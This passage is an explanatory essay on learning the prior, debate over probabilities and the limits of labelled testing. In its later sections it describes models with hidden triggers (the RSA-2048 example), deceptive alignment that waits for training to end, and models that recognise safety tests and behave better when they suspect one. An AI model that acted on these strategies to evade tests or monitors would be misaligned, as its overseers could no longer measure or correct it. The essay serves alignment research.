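Christiano thought the assumption was correct, because a trained network has already compressed D into its weights. Since z only has to match the network, it doesn't need to hold more than the weights do, and he expected it to be about the same size. That is still a lot to read. A person reading one weight per second without a break would need about 317 years to read ten billion weights.

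In the same exchange, Christiano said he had moved away from the idea of a library much bigger than the network. He thought that if z has to perform as well as the weights, it probably has to look a lot like them. He worried that finding a readable version would be very hard and might in some sense just restate the original problem. He decided to ask first whether somebody with plenty of time could use a z of that size, and to consider the limits on people's time later.

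Geoffrey Irving, the DeepMind researcher who devised debate, reached a similar view in notes from January 2021, published with comments from Shah and Hubinger as *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022). He thought z would probably be the network's weights, with the network producing a statement only when somebody asked for one. Christiano hoped that debate or amplification could reproduce the structure of the network's reasoning almost exactly, in steps that people can follow, but Irving doubted this was practical.

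The weights may also represent the world in unfamiliar terms. In a separate interview for AXRP (2021), Christiano described a deliberately simple model that represents the world as atoms bouncing around. Developers could easily use it to find the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room. But to find the action that makes people happy, somebody has to work out how the model's atoms correspond to people.

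Developers could train a translator on cases people have labelled, such as "there is a dog in the room". But the translator might learn the instrumental policy and report a dog whenever a person would say there is one. Christiano acknowledged in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that z will sometimes need a neural network to do this translation, and that this brings back many of the naive strategy's difficulties, which learning the prior was supposed to avoid.

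He told Filan that developers could favour the right translation by preferring translators that are simple or fast, or by checking answers against each other. For example, a bark usually means there is a dog, so answers about the two can be compared even when nobody can label either one. He thought none of these methods was enough, because a translator that predicts what people would say could pass the same checks. He was working on methods that also consider why a translator passes. In an extreme case, its answers about barks and dogs might agree because of a single weight in the network, which would be a very simple explanation.

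A z can also fit D extremely well and teach people nothing if it consists of a network trained on D and the instruction to copy its answers. People who follow it do as well as the network on D, but on D* they depend on the network's generalisation, which developers wanted to avoid. Barnes said that the prior has to penalise "just trust this big black box", and that a z which reveals any of the network's structure should beat it.

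As with the snow rule, the prior can do this only if the readable version fits nearly as well. Suppose people find a readable z a thousand times as plausible as the instruction to trust the network. This gives the readable z a 6.9-point advantage in the score. With a million cases in D, it would lose that advantage if it fell behind by more than about 0.000007 points per case. So if D is large, even a small gap in performance will give the black box the higher score, unless people find the black box almost impossible to believe.

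### A network with notes

Barnes suggests making z a network together with written notes on what its parts do. A note might state that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears, or that the last neuron indicates whether the dog is a husky. Labellers assume that the notes are correct, run the network on a photograph and choose a label based on which parts are active. If the parts for a fluffy coat, pointed ears and a tail are all active, the labellers have good reason to choose "husky".

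This lets people use patterns they could never have written down. The blind labeller no longer has to calculate edges from pixels, because the network does that and the notes describe the result. The notes are also much shorter. Developers can start from a network already trained on D, since it will contain many useful features, and then adjust the weights and the notes together to raise the score.

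Developers can test the notes by measuring how well people label D with them. Suppose a note describes one part as detecting pointed ears and another as detecting floppy ears, but they actually detect boats and aeroplanes. Labellers who rely on this note will get the breeds wrong, so this z scores badly.

The test fails to catch a mistaken note if the note happens to work on D. Since every husky in D stands on snow, labellers do just as well when a note mislabels a snow detector as a husky detector. We then have to rely on the prior to catch the mistake. People can look at how the parts connect and see that the supposed husky detector takes no input from the parts for ears, tails or coats. They would find that implausible whatever the note claims.

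This second check assumes that people know what a sensible structure looks like. For example, they know that a dog's ears matter and the ground under it doesn't. They may not know what to expect from a network that predicts protein shapes or the finances of building contractors. Barnes says it isn't clear what weights and notes would let people understand a calculation well enough to use everything in it or judge whether it is plausible.

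### Taking knowledge from a finished network

Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside trained networks (interpretability), has proposed a related idea called Microscope AI. Developers train a network in the usual way, examine what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves, without deploying the network. In Barnes's summary, this is safer because they don't have to deploy anything that resembles an agent, and they can inspect whatever they use. If they find a concept that generalises badly, such as a husky detector that responds to snow, they can leave it out or correct it.

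Microscope AI starts from a finished network and looks for a readable account of what it knows, while learning the prior means searching among readable accounts from the start. Barnes thinks the two approaches are converging, since both depend on whether such an account exists. They could also share a standard of success if researchers judged an interpretation of a finished network partly by how well it lets people predict the answers in D. This would be more demanding than asking whether the interpretation sounds right.

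OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual neurons and layers respond to in several vision networks, suggests what such an account might look like. Barnes reports that its makers learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart, and people could use that knowledge themselves. But vision is the easiest case, because people can understand an image of an ear at a glance. It is also unclear how much the images left out of what the networks had learned.

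The more recent experiments don't suggest that a complete readable z is close. Canavan and colleagues had trouble extracting even one property, truth, from language models, and Biddulph and colleagues found that readable instructions often performed worse than reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect because neither team tried to write notes for a whole network, but reading one yes-or-no property should be much easier than reading everything a network knows.

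### How plausible is a whole library?

Even if developers find a z that people can read in small pieces, people still have to judge how plausible it is as a whole. The score includes Prior(z), which is most directly interpreted as the probability that every statement in z is true.

For a long text, that probability will be tiny. A thousand independent statements, each 99 per cent likely, are all true with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. This is not a problem by itself, because the search only compares scores. The thousand statements lower the score by about 10 points, and if they improve the predictions, a large D can easily make up the difference. But statements in a library are not independent, and the right probability depends on how they are related.

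Irving shows this with four versions of a sentence about huskies. The first is "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", and the others change a few words. He adds "Tomatoes are usually red" and supposes that each of the five sentences has a 90 per cent chance of being true. The husky sentences are almost certainly all true or all false, so the chance that all four are true is still about 90 per cent. The chance that all five sentences are true is about 81 per cent. Treating all five as independent would give 59 per cent.

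In a longer text, the same mistake could change which z wins. Treating a hundred versions of the husky sentence as independent would subtract about 10.4 points too many from the score, nearly twice the 5.3 points by which the description of a wolf-like dog beat the snow rule. A debater who wanted people to reject a good z could exploit this by choosing statements that seem independent but aren't. Irving compares this to lying with statistics.

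People usually deal with such questions by basing their argument on a few statements whose connections they can think through. Irving therefore considered what he called the n-way assumption, that the probability of all of z can be calculated from the probabilities of groups of n statements. It can't hold for every set of statements, as two coins are enough to show. Take the statements "the first coin lands heads" and "the second coin lands heads", and add one of these:

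| Third statement | Each statement is true | Any given pair is true | All three are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two coins agree | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A third coin lands heads | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| The two coins differ | 1/2 | 1/4 | never |

Someone who looks only at single statements and pairs sees the same numbers in every row. In the last row, a dishonest debater could truthfully say that the two statements in each pair have a 1 in 4 chance of both being true, and use this to suggest that all three might be true.

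Judging statements in larger groups doesn't remove the problem. Suppose z contains 20 statements that each say a different coin lands heads, and one that says the number of heads is even. All 21 are true about once in every million tosses of the 20 coins. If we change "even" to "odd", they can never all be true, but every group of up to 20 statements has the same probability as before. Larger groups also take far more work to judge, because a thousand statements form about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. Networks could imitate people's judgements on most of these, but only if people can judge a sample correctly.

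Such examples are contrived, and real knowledge may be more orderly. For instance, each statement might depend on only a few others. People could then judge small clusters of statements separately and multiply the results.

A z made of text from a neural network probably won't be orderly in this way. These networks can often represent sentences as points in a space of numbers, where nearby points produce similar sentences. We can then move from the husky sentence to the tomato sentence in as many small steps as we like, with each sentence closely related to its neighbours and a little less closely to the ones beyond. We can't limit the number of sentences that each one depends on to ten, because with smaller steps we can find a hundred closely related ones. The path also has no natural division into clusters, because a sentence near any boundary is related to sentences on both sides.

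Bowman and colleagues produced paths like this with an early text-generating network. Their sentences changed less smoothly than Irving's, and one path went straight from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". If z contained both as facts about the same case, the probability that all of z is true would be zero. Irving wanted the network to attach a probability to each statement so that z could include uncertain ones. This might also help with such contradictions, but people would then have to judge whether the probabilities are consistent with each other.

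Dependence can be widespread and still have a simple form. If a person wanders at random and we know where they were at noon, also knowing their morning route doesn't help us predict their afternoon any better. Irving hoped people could choose statements that separate parts of z in a similar way. For example, once we accept that a husky is a wolf-like dog, most other versions of the sentence add almost nothing. He admitted he couldn't state this idea precisely.

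### Debating the probability of z

Shah thought an ordinary debate could settle the matter. In his example, one debater puts the probability of z at 10⁻³⁰, which is 10⁻¹³ for the first half times 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other debater accepts the first figure but puts the second at 10⁻¹¹, which gives 10⁻²⁴ overall. They then split the second half and continue until they disagree about a single sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog". One of them claims that the sentence is 99 per cent likely and that nothing else in z makes much difference.

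Irving replied that this works only if people can rebuild the probability of the whole text from one or two statements at a time. Shah answered that the last step, judging how likely the sentence is given everything else in z, needs more debate. Debaters could quote from the rest of z as they would from any long document. He thought that if this was impossible, ordinary debates about long documents should be impossible too.

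Irving didn't accept this, because debate may work for some questions and not for others. Neither of them could describe what such a debate would look like or whether people could judge it. He took this as evidence that there might be no workable method, or at least that finding one would take research.

Debate can also miss errors spread across many separate conversations. Suppose there are ten possible main causes of delays in building projects, and only one can be right. A model could defend a different cause in each of ten debates, giving each a 30 per cent chance. Each figure might look reasonable, but they add up to 300 per cent. Irving worried about the same problem in a very long ring of gradually changing statements, where no single debate could cover more than a small part. A working version of learning the prior would have to sample statements from all around the ring and lower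 the probabilities if their total was too high. He thought learning the prior could add this to debate.

He gave a more familiar example from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A model could support stimulus in one conversation and a higher minimum wage in another without anyone noticing the contradiction. If both questions came up in the same debate, the opponent could expose it by asking about supply.

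Hubinger suggested letting debaters point out how the model would have answered a different question before it had seen the current one. An opponent could then use the answer about wages in the debate about stimulus. But people can correct a contradiction only if someone can show it to them briefly, which might be impossible when it involves thousands of statements at once. Hubinger also suggested putting links in debate transcripts so that people could open more detail when they needed it. A transcript could then refer to far more text than a judge can read, though he wasn't sure how much this would help in practice.

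### Is it time to give up?

Shah saw three ways to rely on small groups of statements even though they don't determine the whole. Researchers could show that debaters can't exploit the gap. They could argue that a slightly wrong prior does little harm. Or they could have people consider larger groups of statements as AI systems become more capable, so that a misleading argument is always too hard for the system to find.

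Irving thought that a softer version of Shah's first option might work, and otherwise wasn't sure that learning the prior would work at all. He argued that a more intelligent opponent can't always find a flaw in an approximation. Computers round numbers, for example, but for some calculations mathematicians can prove that the error stays within a fixed margin. Even a very clever opponent can't find an input that breaks that guarantee. If researchers understood how small groups of statements can mislead people, as in the simple case of the coin examples, they might be able to allow a similar margin in judging z.

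He also thought people might not need to judge everything. If a method could settle a vast number of questions, the system could report uncertainty about the rest. Whether this is competitive depends on how much of a network's advantage comes from the questions people would have to leave out.

A later commentator on Irving's notes asked whether it was time for researchers to give up on such details and work directly on understanding the weights of ordinary networks, since the details matter only if a long chain of untested ideas works. The commentator was undecided, partly because the problems seemed more fundamental the longer they thought about them.

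Irving's reply suggests that interpretability would have the same problem. If some of a network's knowledge is statistical, any tool that explains it to people has to make simplifying assumptions that leave something out. He saw two ways this could be safe. What people miss could be small enough to fit within the available safety margins, or developers could find a way to make the system act only on the knowledge that people can read. The second would need something like a solution to eliciting latent knowledge.

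## Which failures can survive every labelled check?

Even if people can judge the background knowledge and correctly label a random sample of D*, a model that agrees with every label could still do something terrible after release.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

A reader of Christiano's proposal described a failure that could survive every labelled check. Developers train a model on N answers and then use it on 10N questions from the same pool. The model can't distinguish training from use, but it gives a catastrophic answer at random, on average once in every 10N questions.

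If N is 10,000, the model fails once in 100,000 questions. The chance that it gets through training without a failure is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

and the chance that it fails at least once in the next 100,000 questions is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.632

So the model passes training about 90 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in use about 63 per cent of the time. The chance that it does both is 57 per cent. This is consistent with the zero-error bound, because 10,000 correct answers only show that the error rate is probably below 0.03 per cent, which is 30 times this model's failure rate.

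Developers could test for longer. Let q be the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole period of use, and let the test contain n times as many questions as that period. The chance that the model passes the test and then fails in use is

q · (1 − q)^n

This is small for a model that fails very often, because the test catches it, and for one that hardly ever fails. The highest value lies in between, at q = 1/(n + 1):

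| Length of the test compared with the period of use | Highest chance of passing the test and then failing |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 72% |
| Equal | 25% |
| 10 times | 3.5% |
| 100 times | 0.4% |

The last row requires a hundred million labelled answers for a model that will answer a million questions. Hubinger has accepted that such tests might deal with failures that occur at random. But the tests would cost too much if people had to supply the labels.

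Christiano conceded the reader's point but replied that, without labels on D*, developers "weren't even in the game" because they could not tell whether an answer was good or bad. With labels, the remaining problem is robustness, which other methods might solve.

### Searching for failures on purpose

The main method he had in mind is adversarial training. An adversary, which may be a person or another model, searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs. A good adversary might take an afternoon to find a one-in-a-million failure that a random sample would include only by luck.

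Labels matter because the adversary has to recognise a failure when it finds one. Suppose it finds that a forecasting model predicts a ten-year delay for one railway station. If nobody can say what a sensible forecast would be, the developers can't tell whether the prediction is a mistake or a real insight.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried the method on a task where people can judge the answers. A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a classifier had to block every continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team trained it on those. Contractors could still find failures afterwards, but finding one took about twice as long, 26 minutes instead of 13 with a tool that helped them and 44 instead of 20 without it. The classifier's performance on ordinary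 cases stayed the same, so a test on a random sample would not have revealed the improvement.

Christiano doesn't expect searching alone to be enough. He imagines that the Nth kind of failure takes 2^N seconds to find. Developers would then find 16 kinds in a day, 24 in a year and 31 in a century. A deployed model will encounter far more situations than any adversary can try, so it will eventually fail in ways that the developers missed.

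He concentrates on failures in which a model stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. A model merely confused by a strange input can also do great harm when the stakes are high, but its mistakes don't systematically work against what people value. He thinks preventing every such mistake is neither possible nor necessary.

### Failures that wait for a cue

A model that fails only under a certain condition can pass a test of any length if the condition never arises during the test. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes published as a factoring challenge. Nobody is known to have found the primes. The largest challenge number factored by 2020 has 829 bits, and factoring it took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core.

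Imagine a model that works as follows:

1. It looks for two factors of RSA-2048 in its input.
2. If it finds a pair of numbers, it multiplies them to see whether they are correct.
3. If they are, it behaves badly. Otherwise, it behaves well.

A random sample of current cases contains no such factors, so the model's outputs match every label. An adversary can't trigger the bad behaviour either, even if it understands exactly how the model works, because it would first have to factor the number. Once somebody publishes the factors, they will appear in the model's inputs and trigger the bad behaviour.

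In an interview for AXRP, Hubinger attributed the difficulty to the fact that recognising a triggering input is easier than producing one. The model only has to recognise the input, but the adversary has to produce it. A similar difference helped people earlier, when they could check a model's factors far more easily than find them, but here it works against them.

Hubinger explained what he calls deceptive alignment with an example he described as "not necessarily realistic". In it, developers train a model to reach the end of a maze, where there is always a green arrow, and the model acquires the goal of reaching green arrows. If it also predicts that training will change this goal whenever it misses the end of the maze, its best plan is to go to the end every time until training is over. It then has a reason to look for signs that training is over, and the most reliable are those its developers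 can't fake. Nobody designed the agents in CoinRun, the game with the coin by the wall, to deceive anyone, and their mistake showed up as soon as researchers moved the coin. A deceptive model would detect that the coin had moved and might infer that it was being tested.

This is why Hubinger holds that training and deployment data are never i.i.d., even if people draw both from the same pool. Events happen after training that nobody could have put into the data. A model that can read the internet can find out what year it is and whether anyone has factored RSA-2048. It may also learn how closely people are watching it and whether other AI systems have started to misbehave. Ordinary models will ignore most of this, but the labels can't show which models ignore it, because every label predates these events.

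One researcher suggested to Hubinger that developers could hide the difference between training and deployment. They would train a model only in randomly generated artificial worlds, to make predictions when it could be confident and ask the user otherwise. If the real world looked like another of these worlds, the model could not detect that training had ended. Hubinger doubted that such a model could compete with one trained on real data. He thought any model useful enough to compete would have access to text that reveals where it is.

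Another approach is to let the adversary describe a situation in which the model would fail, or propose a pattern of activity inside the model, without supplying a real input that causes it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, by Hubinger, develops this approach from an idea of Christiano's. For the RSA model, the adversary could specify "an input that contains the two factors". This requires tools for seeing what a network would do in a situation that nobody can create, so it depends on the same progress in interpretability as Barnes's network with notes.

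One objection to this is that the adversary might describe a condition that can never occur, and developers would then punish the model for something harmless. An adversary allowed to change the model's internal activity can also make a safe model look dangerous. For example, a safe model may contain a part that predicts what a hostile system would do, and the adversary could connect this part to the model's actions. The adversary could also miss a real failure, because a network could carry out the RSA check in such a tangled way that nobody recognises it. There is no efficient general method for telling whether two circuits compute the same thing.

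### Models that recognise tests

A cue simpler than a factored number may be enough for a model. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published evidence that models often recognise safety tests from ordinary clues. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across more than 180 test environments, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

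But the models often wrote in their reasoning that this was probably a test. The team found that this belief made the models take fewer covert actions, while believing it wasn't a test made them take more. The team therefore couldn't rule out that part of the fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent came from the models recognising the tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases when it believes its actions are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

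This had become a practical obstacle by February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in early versions of the model. But these versions mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review commissioned by governments, also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

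Remarks of this kind are an imperfect measure, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. The results also don't show that any current model is waiting for a chance to pursue a hidden goal. A model might behave better in tests because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on the measured failure rate.

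### Tests built from real use

Labelling a true random sample of deployment cases avoids part of this problem, because those cases contain no invented scenario for a model to recognise. But a new model has no deployment cases before release, so developers have tried to approximate them by reusing conversations people had with earlier models.

OpenAI researchers described one way of doing this in December 2025. They take a past ChatGPT conversation with identifying details removed, delete the last reply and have the new model write another. They found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched the web. Testers who write scenarios about sabotage or blackmail would have been unlikely to look for that. The simulations based on 1.3 million conversations, described earlier, also start from real user messages.

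Conversations are easy to replay because only the model's next reply has to be generated. An agent's work is much harder to reproduce. If the original agent edited a customer's database, a new agent may make a different edit, and the testers then have to simulate how the database, files and websites would have responded. Any mistake in the simulation gives the new agent a clue that the situation isn't real.

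Old conversations also can't contain new events. A test built from conversations from March won't show how the model reacts to something that first happens in June, even if every conversation is genuine.

### Checking after release

Developers can go on labelling random cases while people use the model. If a new event triggers bad behaviour, some of the bad answers will then appear among the labelled ones. Suppose that people check 1 per cent of the model's answers, and that it starts to fail. The chance that 500 failures all escape is

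0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 per cent. On average, the first failure they catch is the hundredth. This works even for the RSA model, because the checkers don't need to know what the cue is or to have seen it before.

The checks have to be unpredictable. Shah pointed out that if a model could predict which answers people would examine, it could behave well on only those, for instance by working out the output of the program that picks them. Hubinger thought it wouldn't be very hard to choose cases truly at random.

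A single failure has a 99 per cent chance of escaping the checks. Checks at this rate help only if developers can tolerate the first hundred or so failures, plus any more that occur while people write the labels and retrain the model. A company that sends out a hundred wrong invoices can apologise and correct them. If a single action by the model can destroy the company, the checkers will almost certainly be too late. The learners that ask a mentor for help are meant for such cases because they ask before acting, but they have to notice that a case is unfamiliar.

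Hubinger uses this to answer people who think that continual retraining removes distribution shift. Each new case still differs in some way from all the earlier ones, and the model has to respond before anyone can train it on the result. Retraining lets developers correct errors, but they already have other ways to do that, such as switching the model off. The important question is whether an error could be so bad that none of these would work.

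He also describes how small errors could combine. If one model goes wrong, the systems that deal with it face unfamiliar situations, which makes them more likely to go wrong too. The failures could then spread faster than people can collect labels.

### When no single decision matters much

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano defines the setting in which it is enough to correct failures after they happen. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. This requires that AI systems cannot corrupt their own training or seize control of resources quickly.

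Christiano's goal is that the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, should grow no faster than

ρ · k · √T

This is the first term from the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, with ρ instead of v for the largest loss that a single decision can cause. As before, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect and T is the total number of decisions. Christiano defines the loss from one decision by asking how good the future would be if the system made that decision and then acted as intended from then on. The total loss is the sum of these losses, so the problem reduces to making each decision nearly as well as the intended system would.

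The greatest possible loss is ρ · T, if every decision goes as badly as it can. Leaving out constants, the bound is a fraction k/√T of that:

| Decisions before retraining takes effect (k) | One million decisions | 100 million decisions | 10 billion decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | No useful limit | 10% | 1% |

Fast retraining and a long period of use both help a great deal, but the resulting losses are still measured as fractions of the greatest possible loss. If one decision could destroy everything that people care about, ρ is as large as the total value at stake, and the bound does not rule out losing all of it.

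The formula comes from a theorem about simple models, for which training can always reach the best solution by steadily reducing the loss. No such proof exists for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them, partly because any difficulty in training would also hold back the intended system used for comparison. He adds that a low-stakes world could still go badly if people don't understand what the systems are doing, since things could get worse in many small steps. Assuming correct labels removes that danger here, but doesn't settle whether the real world is low-stakes.

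Christiano does not assume that this will remain true. In his AXRP interview, he described a world of ten billion people and a hundred billion AI systems about as capable as people. If the systems turned out to be working towards something else, people might have nobody else to do the work, and the systems might also have taken over the means of replacing them. Each decision to hand over a task might have been easy to reverse at the time, but together the decisions could become irreversible.

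### From safe cases to dangerous ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that the decisive cases will be high-stakes. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that developers can't teach a powerful system to be safe by letting it act, observing whether it kills anybody and labelling the result, because they may not survive the first failure. They have to train it in conditions where even a badly behaved system could do no serious harm, and what it learns there must carry over to conditions where it could do such harm.

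On this account, nobody can obtain a random sample of D*, because D* includes dangerous cases, and finding out how the model behaves in them means taking the risk that the labels are meant to prevent. People might know what the right action would be in such a case and still be unable to run the test.

Yudkowsky expects the shift to be large, partly because raising a system's intelligence gives it new options, which changes the distribution by itself. Some problems may also appear only once a system is more intelligent. A system can't seriously consider overpowering its developers until it has a real chance of success, and training a weaker system not to do so in a toy setting might produce only a shallow habit. To solve such problems early, while they are still harmless, developers would have to predict all the important ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still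 work later. If capabilities rise quickly, he expects many of the old safeguards to fail at about the same time.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people now live in very different conditions from their ancestors, and they use contraception. He treats evolution as the one known case in which optimisation produced general intelligence. Hubinger also uses the example, but he warned in his interview that relying on it can easily mislead, because people are not machine-learning models. Developers can inspect a network, choose its training data and run it again, and evolution did none of these things.

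In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. Developers can therefore be wrong about which conditions are safe, even before they build the kind of system Yudkowsky has in mind.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides a model's possible inputs into safe and dangerous ones. An input is dangerous if it gives the model a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, but the model has to behave well on a dangerous input the first time it receives one. Carlsmith accepts that this step from safe to dangerous inputs is the central difficulty, and calls it "generalization without room for mistakes".

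Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although his friend has never had it. Engineers also landed people on the moon at the first attempt. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he replies to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares that the model only has to be safe on the inputs it actually receives, not on every dangerous input that anyone could imagine. He concedes that this doesn't deal with models that fake good behaviour, or with models that respect a prohibition and find a harmful plan just outside it.

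Carlsmith's own approach starts with getting a model to follow instructions on safe inputs. Developers then have to make sure that it isn't faking, because a model that is trying to mislead them can spoil all the other evidence. If they manage both, they still have to find out whether anything else about dangerous inputs would change its behaviour. But the model would no longer be hiding the answer, and they could study similar changes among safe inputs. They might, for example, gradually give it more authority, keeping each stage harmless, and see whether it still follows instructions. The instructions must also rule out harmful behaviour, which he considers the easiest part.

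He draws his evidence partly from tools for looking inside networks and partly from large numbers of behavioural experiments. Psychologists can run only a few slow experiments on people, whereas developers can test the same model on millions of inputs, change its training and test it again. He thinks developers could eventually learn more this way about how a model will behave than anyone knows about a person in a position of trust.

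Yudkowsky would answer that these experiments all take place on the safe side, and Carlsmith himself points out that the safe side shrinks as models improve. A weak model can do little harm in most conversations, but one that is very good at manipulating people might be dangerous to talk to at all, and one that is very good at hacking might be dangerous to run on an ordinary network. Unless developers get better at containing such models, they will have fewer safe cases to label.
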